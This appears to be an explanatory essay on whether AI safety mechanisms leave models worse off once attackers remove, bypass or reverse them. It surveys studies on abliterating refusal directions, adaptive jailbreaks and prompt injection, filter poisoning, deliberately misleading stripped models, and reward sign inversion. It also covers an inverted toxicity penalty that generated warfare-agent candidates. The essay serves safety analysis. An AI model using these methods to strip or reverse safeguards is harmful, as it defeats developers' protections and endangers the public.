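# Can a safety mechanism leave an AI model worse off once attackers switch it off?

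## What "switched off" and "worse off" mean

A safety mechanism is anything developers add to an AI model, or to the system around it, to reduce harmful behaviour. Examples include training that teaches a chatbot to decline requests for weapon-making instructions, and a separate program that scans the chatbot's answers and withholds some of them. Attackers regularly get past both. Developers still add them, partly because of an argument they seldom write down. They reason that if the mechanism fails, the attacker only gets the model that would have existed without it, so the worst outcome is wasted effort. Testing that argument requires defining exactly when a mechanism is off and which model the result should be compared with.

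### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build one in stages. During pre-training, they feed the network enormous amounts of text, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network predicts well which token (a word or part of one) comes next. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge and will continue almost any text in the same manner.

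Post-training then shapes how the model uses that knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Post-training includes refusal training, in which some of the examples are harmful requests and the good answer is to decline. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the resulting model as one that follows instructions across a wide range of tasks and refuses those that violate its developer's policies.

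Refusal training therefore comes late and is added on top of knowledge the model already has. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, distinguish it from attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by filtering the pre-training data. Even training aimed at the knowledge itself can be shallow. They report that researchers have reversed "unlearning", which is meant to suppress hazardous capabilities, by further training on fewer than 100 examples.

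### Where the mechanisms sit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates safeguards "baked into the model parameters", such as refusal training, from external ones that operate while the system runs. The external safeguards differ from one another in ways that affect what an attacker ends up with.

Some mechanisms are only text, such as safety instructions in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message, or special tokens that mark which parts of the input the model should trust. Others act during decoding, the step that chooses the next token based on the model's scores for every possible token. *CARE* (2025) lists three places to intervene during decoding: the settings that control how random the choice is, the scores themselves, and the text that the model has to continue.

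A filter is a separate component that can block an input or an output but cannot change it. A wrapper rewrites, copies or adds to the input, or combines several answers into one, without changing the model's weights. One product can do both. The system in *Safety Context Injection* (2026) first assesses a request and refuses it if the risk is plain, which is filtering. Otherwise it passes the request on with a safety assessment attached, which is wrapping. The distinction matters because a filter that fails to block leaves the model with the input it would have had anyway, while a wrapper changes what the model sees even when it fails to help.

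In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) define an input wrapper as a function D: X → X, from prompts to prompts. They prove that if the space of prompts is connected, a wrapper that is continuous (treats similar prompts similarly) and preserves the model's usefulness cannot make every output safe. Under these conditions, some prompt always gets past the wrapper, but the theorem does not establish whether an attacker who finds one does better than with no wrapper.

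How much of this an attacker can change depends on their access. Someone using a hosted model can send text and read replies, but the filters, wrappers and system prompt stay on the developer's machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without any of the external parts, and edit its weights. Russinovich (2026) observes in *Fool's Gold* that copies with the refusals removed appear within days of essentially every popular model's release.

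### Measuring an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates often count goals rather than attempts, so a harmful request scores as a success if any one of many tries works. If a single try succeeds with probability q, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

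Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from a published comparison in which one attack method had that many responses per request to choose from and the other had one. The paper reported success rates of 89% for the first method and 31% for the second, and concluded that the first was more effective. They also ran plain harmful requests, with no attack technique, fifty times each against Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open-weight model, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model with one try per request.

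The measured rate also depends on which answers count as harmful, which another model, the judge, usually decides. Judges make mistakes, and their mistakes may differ between systems. In a worked example from the same paper, two systems each give harmful answers half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. A model with a damaged safety mechanism may well write differently from one that never had the mechanism, so their measured rates could differ this much even if both give harmful answers equally often.

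An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Many developers test only against fixed collections of old attacks, which makes their defences look stronger than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers in such tests have different levels of access. Some can inspect the model's weights and internal computations, some can send queries and see its scores, and some see only its final text. Because attackers often get past safety mechanisms, evaluations should separately measure the state of the system afterwards.

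### The fallback assumption

The reference model is the model the developer would have released without the mechanism, and it may still have other safeguards. If a developer adds a filter to a refusal-trained chatbot, the reference model is that chatbot without the filter. The on state is the system with the mechanism working, and the off state is the same system after an attacker has made the mechanism ineffective. The fallback assumption is that **the off state is no worse than the reference model when both face the same attack effort**.

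Much safety engineering relies on this claim. Bengio and colleagues illustrate defence-in-depth, or layering several mechanisms, with slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but one slice can cover the holes in another. A slice of cheese cannot enlarge the holes in the slice behind it, and the analogy implies, without an argument, that the same is true of AI safeguards.

Attackers can switch off a safety mechanism in three ways. They can remove it, as when a parent unscrews a stair gate and leaves the staircase as it was before. They can bypass it, so that it keeps running but has no effect, as when a burglar climbs through a window while the front-door alarm stays armed. Or they can reverse it, using its signal to do the opposite of what was intended, as when a teenager finds the household's list of forbidden films and uses it to choose what to watch. Removing the gate leaves the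 household no worse off than if it had never bought one, but the list makes the forbidden films easier for the teenager to find.

The same mechanism can withstand one way of switching it off and fail against another. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports experiments on attention heads, the parts of a network that determine which earlier tokens feed into the next step of its computation. Deleting the heads most involved in refusal did not break refusal, because the rest of the network compensated. Keeping the heads but redirecting their attention away from the safety instructions got past refusals in up to 36% of cases, a weakness that testing deletion alone would have missed.

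### Worse than what?

Accounts of successful attacks tend to compare the off state with the on state. For example, a protected model might give harmful answers 2% of the time before an attack and 30% of the time after it. This shows that the attack worked, but not whether the mechanism did any damage. The model might have given harmful answers 30% of the time if the mechanism had never been added, in which case the attacker has only undone a benefit. Showing that a mechanism leaves a model worse off requires comparing the off state with the reference model.

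The tester also has to put equal effort into attacking both models. If the reference model gets one plain request and the off state gets 400 optimised ones, the off state will look worse even if the two models are identical, for the reason that Chouldechova and colleagues give. The burden on ordinary users should be equal too. *One Word Opens the Gate* (2026), a study of models that approve or block the actions of AI agents, makes the undefended model stricter until it blocks as much legitimate traffic as the defended one, then compares the two. One defence in that study lowered the attacker's success within ten tries from 88% to 41%, which the paper describes as "a higher query budget rather than safety".

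Russinovich's experiments include the full set of models: the original, the original after an attack that strips out refusals, the defended model, and the defended model after a fresh attack of the same kind. Comparing the two attacked models tests the fallback assumption. The unusual defence trained the model to give fluent but wrong answers once its refusals were gone. In the seven of eight models that met the study's criteria, 51–90% of the answers to hazardous requests after the attack contained a fatal flaw, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in the attacked originals. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on what "harm" means, which has to be decided before the models are compared. The off state was better than the reference model if harm means a usable answer, but counting every answer that is not a refusal would miss the improvement.

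A low success rate under an adaptive attack can also mislead. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) covers attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. Without a defence, they succeeded 58% of the time in a set of Slack tasks, 19% in banking tasks and never in office-workspace tasks. With Progent, a policy layer outside the model, the average success rate was 4.2% under a standard attack and 2.6% under an adaptive one aimed at Progent itself. This is good news about Progent, but the adaptive attack failed to switch it off, so the effect of a better attack that did so remains unknown.

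The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses a related measure for open-weight releases called marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The fallback comparison is narrower because its only baseline is the same model without the mechanism.

### The break-even share

Let h0 be the harm from the reference model, h1 the harm in the on state and h2 the harm in the off state, each expressed as an attack success rate under equal effort. The fallback assumption then reads

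h2 ≤ h0.

If it fails, the mechanism may still be worth having, because some attackers will never manage to switch it off. Suppose a share p of attackers can do so and the rest cannot. The average harm from the protected system is

(1 − p) × h1 + p × h2, which equals h1 + p × (h2 − h1).

The mechanism lowers average harm as long as this stays below h0. Solving for p gives the break-even share:

p* = (h0 − h1) / (h2 − h1).

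The numerator is the harm that the mechanism prevents when an attacker cannot switch it off. The denominator is the extra harm when an attacker can. The formula assumes that the mechanism works while it is on (h1 below h0) and that an attacker gains something by switching it off (h2 above h1). When h2 equals h0, p* is 1, and when h2 is lower, p* is greater than 1, so in both cases no share of capable attackers can make the mechanism a net loss. The break-even point is below 1 only when the fallback assumption fails.

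Take an invented case in which the reference model gives way to 20% of attacks, the protected model to 2%, and the protected model with its mechanism off to 30%. Then p* = (20 − 2) / (30 − 2) = 18/28, or about 64%. If half of all attackers can switch the mechanism off, average harm is 16%, still an improvement on 20%. If four in five can, it is 24.4%, and the developer would have done better to leave the mechanism out. With h0 and h1 fixed at 20% and 2%, the break-even share falls as the off state gets worse:

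| Harm in the off state (h2) | Break-even share (p*) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 100% |
| 22% | 90% |
| 30% | 64% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 92% | 20% |

In the bottom row, a mechanism with a disastrous off state still passes as long as fewer than one attacker in five can switch it off. But the average weights all attackers equally. Those who can switch a mechanism off are likely to be more skilled and determined, and they may account for most of the damage. If so, p should be their share of the potential damage, which could be far higher than their share of attackers.

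The value of p also changes over time. Once one person has stripped an open-weight model of the mechanism and uploaded the result, anyone else can download it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards and that highly motivated malicious actors are the concern. If every serious attacker can easily switch the mechanism off, none of them will face h1, so the break-even share p* is irrelevant and only the comparison between h2 and h0 matters. The break-even share is more useful for hosted systems, where switching a mechanism off may take rare skill and the developer can repair the weakness afterwards.

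### Why the assumption is plausible, and how it can fail

When a safety mechanism is outside the weights, as a filter is, removing it makes the assumption true by construction. The same weights receive the same input and produce the same distribution of answers as the reference model. Fooling a filter can have much the same effect. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), attackers who corrupted 1% of a filter's training samples made it pass 87% of harmful requests as safe. Each of those requests then reached the same model it would have reached without a filter.

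Some bypasses of other mechanisms also leave the model close to its baseline. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeed against models with defensive prompts and those that succeed against the same models without them. In *One Word Opens the Gate*, one attacked model approved what it should have blocked in 99% of cases with the best defensive wording tested, compared with 98% with no defence. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes a tool that corrects unsafe adapters (small sets of extra weights that users add to a model). An attacker who prepared an adapter to cancel the correction restored the original adapter's unsafe behaviour.

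Mechanisms in the weights come with no such guarantee. An attacker who edits a trained model produces a new model, which may be very similar to the reference model that would have existed without the training, or hardly similar at all. The guarantee is also in doubt for mechanisms that stay in place while an attacker works around them.

The assumption can fail in at least five ways. First, a mechanism may carry a signal that attackers can reverse. *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that attackers can use a model's trained ability to recognise harmful content to obtain that content, which would make the better-trained model more exposed. Second, training may tie behaviour to a cue, and the cue can be the off state itself. Russinovich trained a model to print a harmless marker, which appeared in 0.55% of responses before an attack on the model's refusals and in 99.98% after it. Third, the mechanism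 is a new component to attack. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), some models that had refused every single-turn attack on their own gave way to as many as 11% of them once testers added a defence that processes the input. Fourth, safety training can change what else the model learns. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) documented this in an earlier generation of systems, where hardening a model against manipulated inputs made it easier for outsiders to work out whose records were in its training data. Fifth, a defence may give feedback that makes the attacker's search easier. Nasr and colleagues fed the confidence scores of four filters back into an automated search and beat three of them more than 90% of the time, though they did not measure how much the scores contributed.

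## What remains when refusal training is stripped from the weights

The most common way to switch off a safety mechanism is to edit the refusals out of an open-weight model. According to Russinovich, anyone with the weights can do this in minutes on consumer hardware, and the resulting chatbot answers most requests its developer wanted it to decline. Under the fallback assumption, this chatbot is no worse than one that never learned to refuse. Testing that requires a model with the same pre-training and the same training in following instructions, but no examples of declining. Developers have little reason to build such a model, and most studies instead compare the released chatbot before and after the edit.

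### Refusal as a direction

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer passes the next a long list of numbers called activations. This list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where harmful and harmless requests tend to land in different regions. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models and found that a single direction in this space largely controlled refusal. Shifting the activations along it made the models refuse, and removing it suppressed refusal while leaving most other behaviour intact. Practitioners call edits based on this finding abliteration.

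Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, reviews later work on how many directions control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, spanning several dimensions, that control it. Piras and colleagues reported that removing several directions worked better than removing one. But the extra directions may matter less than their number suggests. When Joad and colleagues steered models along distinct refusal directions, each gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Researchers still disagree about how many directions matter, but all the proposed numbers are tiny compared with the thousands of dimensions available, which helps explain why a small edit can undo so much training.

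Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied the effect in twelve near-identical one-billion-parameter models. They took three base models from separate pre-training runs on the same data and gave four copies of each the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. Copies of the same base model had almost parallel refusal directions (average cosine 0.95, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The average between copies of different base models was −0.02.

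Removing a model's own direction raised its non-refusal rate on plainly harmful requests from 22–30% to 80–98%. Removing a random direction changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points in the three models that Chang and colleagues checked, so the loss of refusal came from removing the model's own direction and not from editing in general. The edited models still wrote coherently, with at most 0.5% of their answers to these requests garbled or impossible to judge.

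### Before and after the edit

Refusals might survive better if developers work on safety from the start of training. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, that differed in their pre-training data. One version learned from raw text and another only from text that a classifier rated safe. The other four added rewritten versions of unsafe passages, and some of them also added example refusals, tags marking harmful text (covered in a later section), or both. The study also included four widely used open models. Each of the ten models answered 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after an edit that removed one direction, and GPT-5 judged which answers were refusals.

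Of the six versions, the one with safe text and rewritten passages refused the largest number of harmful requests before the edit, but lost many of those refusals afterwards. The version with every ingredient lost the fewest refusals. Among the widely used models, Llama 3.3 lost many refusals and Qwen3 lost none.

Qwen3's result mostly reflects the limits of the edit. Agnihotri and colleagues used the 14-billion-parameter version, and Russinovich later stripped the refusals from a model of the same name and size. Russinovich's protocol required attacks to cut refusals to 20% or less on test requests, and called for a stronger search whenever an attempt fell short. The SmolLM2 version with every ingredient was tested only against the one simple edit, so it may not withstand a stronger attack either.

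Young tested whether newer models resist the removal of refusal training better than their predecessors. The study covers five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Young edited each model with several methods under the same search budget, then gave each edited version 972 harmful requests. Before editing, the models refused 56–90% of these requests.

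There was no general trend. After edits that remove directions, the newer release refused between 1 point less and 37 points more often than the older one. With a method that adjusts the weights more broadly, the range was 26 points less to 34 points more. The 37-point gap came from the OLMo pair, whose unedited models had refused almost equally often (83% and 84%). It was also the only gap between the main pairs that clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs under both of Young's estimates. When Young repeated the edits on the smallest pair with a different random seed, refusal rates changed by a median of 9 points and by as much as 25.

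How often a model still refuses after such an edit depends on how hard the editor tried. Young's most thorough edits left Qwen3.8-27B refusing 14% of the requests and Olmo-3.1-32B refusing 11%, while edited copies that other people had already published refused about 1%. Average scores on five benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points across Young's 42 edited models, so an attacker keeps nearly all of the original model's knowledge and general ability.

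### The missing reference model

None of these three studies compares a stripped model with one that had the same training except for the refusals. The closest comparison is Agnihotri and colleagues' raw-text version of SmolLM2, which was pre-trained without any of the safety ingredients. But it refused some harmful requests before the edit and fewer after it, so it had learned some refusal behavior. Young compares newer models with older ones, all of which refuse, and Chang and colleagues gave all twelve of their models safety training.

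In a side experiment, Chang and colleagues retrained their three base models with different safety examples in place of the usual ones. Leaving out safety examples altogether would have produced something very like the missing reference model. Their results also suggest that the reference model should start from the same base model as the stripped one, because a model from another pre-training run would differ for reasons unrelated to refusal training. They measured how often each of thousands of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) succeeded against each model. Across 25 pre-training datasets, these success rates correlated at 0.98 between copies of the same base model, but at only 0.81 between models from separate pre-training runs on the same data.

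Even with a reference model, counting refusals could hardly show that the stripped model is worse. A model that never learned to refuse should answer nearly every harmful request, so its non-refusal rate would be close to 100%, and the stripped model's could not be much higher. Chang and colleagues' edited models, with non-refusal rates of 80–98%, would almost certainly pass the test, and so would most of Young's. If stripping leaves a model worse off than its reference, the difference has to appear in what it writes when it complies.

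### Answers that are neither refusals nor harmful

A model that doesn't refuse a request for a weapon recipe may still give only a vague overview, a lecture, or a procedure that does not work. In Young's four main pairs, one automatic classifier rated 75.1% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful, and another rated 55.8% as harmful. These models refused 32% of requests on average, so about 51% of all requests produced a harmful answer by the first classifier and 38% by the second. A before-and-after study that reported only refusals would have put this share at 68%.

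Neither classifier establishes the true rate. Young did not check them against human judgments of the edited models' answers. Young also cut off every answer at 512 tokens, which truncated about two-thirds of the non-refusals, and a classifier may rate the first half of a dangerous procedure as harmless. Automatic judges can also mistake refusals for compliance. Chang and colleagues labelled 1,148 answers to jailbreaks by hand and found 212 refusals that the automatic judge had counted as compliance, but only 10 errors in the opposite direction. Those answers came from unedited models, so the error makes intact models look easier to break than they are.

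A model's willingness to comply with unsafe requests also doesn't always match its skill. Young cites an experiment in which removing a refusal direction raised a model's compliance with such requests from 10% to 47%, but raised its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Russinovich had a judge check whether hazardous procedures from stripped models would work. Among the study's ordinary baseline models, the share of answers with a fatal flaw ranged from 2% for Gemma 4 31B to 45% for gpt-oss-20b, so these two models could refuse equally often and still pose very different risks.

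### What safety training does to harmful generation

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that safety training changes more in a model than whether it refuses. If so, removing the refusal behavior would not restore the reference model.

Orgad and colleagues looked for weights that contribute to harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set those weights to zero. Disabling between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion, sharply reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks. The reduction reflected more than extra caution, because when they also removed the model's ability to refuse, it often produced incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer. The weights they identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, also mattered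 for others, such as hate speech and instructions for physical violence. General abilities mostly survived, although the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions about finance.

To see where this arrangement comes from, Orgad and colleagues compared models before and after alignment training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to favour approved behaviour. They disabled more and more weights and tracked how much ordinary ability each model lost as its harmful answers declined. Aligned models lost much less ordinary ability for the same drop in harmful answers, which means the weights responsible for those answers were fewer and more separate from the rest.

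In OLMo 3 7B checkpoints up to the end of supervised fine-tuning, the separation mostly disappeared once the researchers disabled refusal. It remained after the next stage, in which the model learns to prefer better answers over worse ones. Mistral 7B Instruct, which learned to follow instructions but had no explicit alignment training, showed no separation when it could not refuse. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that without a controlled experiment they cannot fully distinguish the effect of alignment from that of additional training in general. Some of the pre-trained Qwen models also refused requests before any official alignment, which also suggests that a clean reference model is hard to find.

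If the finding holds, stripping refusals from an aligned model does not restore the reference model. Orgad and colleagues found that refusal and harmful generation depend on largely different weights, and that disabling one leaves the other working. An edit aimed at refusal would therefore leave in place the concentrated set of weights that produces harmful answers, whereas a model without alignment training would have the same ability spread across more weights and mixed in with its other abilities.

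This difference between the two models does not make the stripped one more dangerous. The study measures how separable the harmful ability is, not whether a stripped model gives worse answers than its reference. Concentration might help defenders, who could disable the relevant weights before release. That would give open-weight models only limited protection, because further training on harmful examples largely restored the ability. Some of the retrained models, though, imitated the form of a harmful answer without any usable content. Attackers might also find a compact mechanism easier to locate and strengthen.

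### A model that gives wrong answers once stripped

In all of these cases, the off state is a by-product of training for something else. Russinovich instead set out to design the off state with Fool's Gold (August 2026), the defence that makes a stripped model give fluent but wrong answers. Carrying out a chemical or biological procedure takes time and money, so a source that is often wrong and gives no sign of when is much less useful to an attacker. During training, the method simulates the stripped model and teaches it to change a critical detail in its answers, such as a quantity or a temperature. Separate objectives keep the intact model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests close to the original's.

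The marker experiment shows that training can tie a behaviour to the stripped state. Copies of Qwen3-14B that learned the marker in the simulated stripped state printed it almost only after a real attack. When Russinovich taught other copies the marker in the ordinary state, under identical constraints on their other behaviour, they printed it 78% of the time before the attack and 0.14% after it.

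Stripping refusals from a model can erase one learned behaviour and activate another that tests of the intact model would almost entirely miss. Russinovich used this effect to make the stripped model less useful to attackers, but warns that others could use the same method to plant misleading behaviour.

The two stripped models are the most relevant of the study's four conditions here. The stripped original is a valid baseline for measuring the effect of Fool's Gold, but not the effect of refusal training, because both models received that training. The table gives the share of answers with a fatal flaw for the seven models that met the study's criteria. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, did not meet them, and its share rose only from 14% to 20%.

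| Model | Fatal flaws, stripped original | Fatal flaws, stripped defended model | Procedures recovered from 64 answers, defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% | no valid test |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7% | 65% | 37.5% (exploratory) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% | no valid test |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10% | 51% | no valid test |
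| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 62.5% |

These flaw rates come from an automatic judge and probably overstate the benefit. A specialist in chemical and biological hazards, who did not know the judge's verdicts, confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws it reported but also found many it missed, especially in answers from the undefended models. Correcting for these errors cuts the estimated improvement roughly in half, though it remains positive in every audited model.

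The last column of the table shows what an attacker can recover by asking the same question 64 times and combining the answers. This works when the correct details recur and the false ones vary. It produced a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 requests with the defended Qwen3-14B, compared with 18 of 24 with the stripped original. In another test of the defended model on 74 requests, 15 of the combined answers were consistent enough for an attacker to trust, but 10 of those still contained a false critical detail. The defense held up much worse on Qwen3.5-27B, where an attacker would have trusted 13 of the 24 combined answers and all 13 were correct.

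Outside information also weakens the defence. When Russinovich retrained the stripped version of the defended Qwen3-14B on hazardous answers from another model, fatal flaws fell from 83% to 30%. The retrained model still got only 38% of the critical details right, so an attacker would have done better with a stripped model that never had the defence, which got 53% right. The study doesn't cover attackers who already have a reliable source of correct answers, since they have little need of the model.

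The result also depends on how an attacker gets past refusal. Removing refusal from the weights of the defended Qwen3-14B yields a model that gives false answers, while bypassing it with a prompt yields roughly the original model. When Russinovich used jailbreaks on the defended model with its weights intact, 19% of the answers it then gave had fatal flaws, about the same as the 20% measured for the original. Testing only one of these attacks would have missed the other outcome.

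Fool's Gold leaves a serious problem unsolved, because a procedure that fails can also cause an accident. A changed temperature might ruin a synthesis or cause an explosion. In an audit of 448 answers, 6.9% of those from defended models contained changes that could increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Even among the false answers that Russinovich prepared as training material, 8.8% could have increased the hazard. The defended model's off state gives attackers fewer usable answers than the reference, but the audit suggests that it is worse if harm means accidents. In that case, the fallback assumption fails.

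People with no harmful intent could also be hurt. Many users download models that someone else has stripped, and some may only want fewer refusals. With gpt-oss-20b, the errors spread beyond hazardous requests. After an attack, the defended version's accuracy on questions about ordinary laboratory protocols was about 10 percentage points lower than the stripped original's. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models and says a release would need a notice that altered copies may confidently state falsehoods. Attackers who read the notice would have more reason to distrust the answers, which is the aim of the defence. But whoever uploads a stripped copy can leave the notice out, so the people who download it would have no warning.

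## When a safety signal can be run in reverse

Removing a model's refusals cancels much of what its safety training added. An attacker may be able to go further and push the model toward harmful answers. To train a model away from harmful answers, developers need a way to tell them from harmless ones, usually a numerical score. An attacker who controls that score can reverse it and train the model to prefer the most harmful answers.

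West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that once training has isolated a model's representation of good and bad from the rest of what it has learned, an attacker may be able to invert that representation and leave the rest intact. They call this a "sign-inversion" attack, and it would make better-aligned models easier to misalign. The paper is an opinion piece that calls for formal study, but the core of its argument follows from the standard theory of training with rewards.

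### Why the same score works in both directions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a reward r, a number that is higher for answers people prefer. A model trained only to increase this reward may stop writing sensible text, so developers also penalise it for diverging from the original model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes this penalty as common practice, partly because it preserves fluency.

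Let p0(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to some prompt, and p(y) the probability after training. Training maximises the average of

r(y) − b × log(p(y) / p0(y)),

where b sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so this expression must have the same value for every answer. Solving for p gives

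p(y) ∝ p0(y) × exp(r(y) / b),

where ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities still have to add up to 1. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, use this formula to work out the best result their training could achieve. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Flipping the sign of the reward, with the closeness penalty still working, gives

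p(y) ∝ p0(y) × exp(−r(y) / b).

Suppose the starting model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, so the odds of harm are 1 to 4, and harmless answers earn a reward 2.5b higher than harmful ones. Training divides the odds by e^2.5, or about 12, which lowers the harmful share to about 2%. Reversed training multiplies the starting odds by the same factor, which raises the harmful share to about 75%. The table also gives the break-even share, which counts attackers who can carry out the reversal.

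| Reward gap (in units of b) | Harmful answers after training | Harmful answers after reversal | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 40% | 36% |
| 2.5 | 2.0% | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 97% | 20% |

A stronger signal leaves the model further above its original harm rate when reversed. Doubling the gap from 2.5 to 5 lowers the trained model's harm rate by less than 2 percentage points but raises the reversed model's by 22. The break-even share still never drops below 20%, because even a perfect signal can only move the two harm rates to 0% and 100%.

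The result also depends heavily on the starting model. If the model gives harmful answers only 1% of the time, reversing a gap of 2.5 raises that to 11%. Reversal can add at most 5 points for a model that already gives them 95% of the time, as one that never learned to refuse might, though it may still shift probability towards the worst of the harmful answers. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the multiplier, because the formula only redistributes probability among answers the model can already give.

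It also describes the end point of ideal training. Ziegler and colleagues found that after the usual amount of training, their models' reward was still significantly below the theoretical optimum, although longer training closed most of the gap.

### A sign error at OpenAI

The same team reversed a reward by accident while training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from novels in a positive, happy tone. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations, and a second model learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward. The team told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even when its tone was positive.

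Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

OpenAI notes that reversing the reward alone tends to produce gibberish, and attributes the fluent output to the bug having reversed the closeness penalty too. A reversed penalty should reward the model for abandoning natural language, so the fluency needs explaining. OpenAI's account doesn't give the arithmetic, but the outcome makes sense if the two flips partly cancelled. Training maximises the reward minus the penalty. Reversing that whole total would reward both bad text and drift away from the starting model, which leads to gibberish. Flipping the penalty a second time would restore its normal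 effect while the reward stayed reversed. The result would be the second formula above, which produces fluent text of the kind labellers liked least.

Another experiment by Ziegler and colleagues confirms how much the penalty matters. They trained a model on an automatic sentiment score with the correct sign but no penalty, and it wrote strings of repeated words that the scorer rated 99.97% likely to be positive. A reversed reward without a working penalty would probably have produced equally useless text.

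The reversed GPT-2 was clearly worse than the original, which continued novels in an ordinary way. The labelling rule probably contributed. It was meant to keep offensive text out, but it also gave that text the lowest scores, which a reversed reward would turn into the highest. Without the rule, the same bug might have produced a model that wrote gloomy fiction instead.

### How finely to grade bad outcomes

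*Hyperexistential separation*, an essay about hypothetical advanced AI, recommends preventing this kind of failure by not giving a system an exact description of the outcomes people fear most. A system that contains such a description is one sign error away from pursuing those outcomes. When people label examples for the system, for instance, they could give every outcome at least as bad as death the same label, without marking which are worse.

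Suppose 19% of the starting model's answers are mildly harmful and 1% are severely harmful. If both kinds receive 2.5b less reward than harmless answers, the formula implies that training cuts severely harmful answers to 0.1%, while reversal raises them to 3.8%. If severely harmful answers receive 5b less instead, training cuts them to 0.008%, but reversal raises them to 32%. Grading harms by severity therefore makes the model slightly safer with the signal on and much more harmful with it reversed. It may still be the right choice for a developer who can keep the reward private and catch sign errors early.

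The essay also rejects the remedy of defining some harmless event as the worst possible outcome, so that a system with a flipped sign would pursue that event instead. It argues that a capable system would recognise this decoy as pointless and leave it out of any successor it designed. The objection is weak for a present-day training run, where the reward comes from a separate program that the model cannot rewrite.

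### An inverted toxicity penalty

In 2022, the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that it had deliberately reversed a safety signal in its molecule-design software. The software is guided by other models' predictions, and it normally rewards useful biological activity and penalises predicted toxicity. While preparing a conference talk on misuse, the company's researchers had it reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, which were absent from its training data, and others were new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

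The researchers did not make any of the molecules or check whether anyone could. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, concludes that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect the software but did not establish that any particular molecule was toxic. To redirect it, the researchers not only changed a sign but also used their own expertise to decide what kind of toxicity to aim for.

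The company did not report running the same software without a toxicity score, so the exercise doesn't show how much the score contributed. But without any measure of toxicity, the software would have had nothing to guide it toward toxic molecules, and the researchers concluded that better predictions of toxicity make such molecules easier to design. They also noted that public datasets are good enough to train a basic toxicity model. An attacker with the right skills could build one, so removing the penalty from commercial software would protect people only from attackers without those skills.

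### Combining an aligned model with its base model

In both cases, the people who reversed the signal already controlled it. Outsiders rarely have the reward a developer used, but they may be able to infer it. According to the formula, training raises the probability of an answer in proportion to exp(r/b), so comparing a model before and after safety training shows which answers the training favoured. Developers who publish both versions therefore reveal much of the signal.

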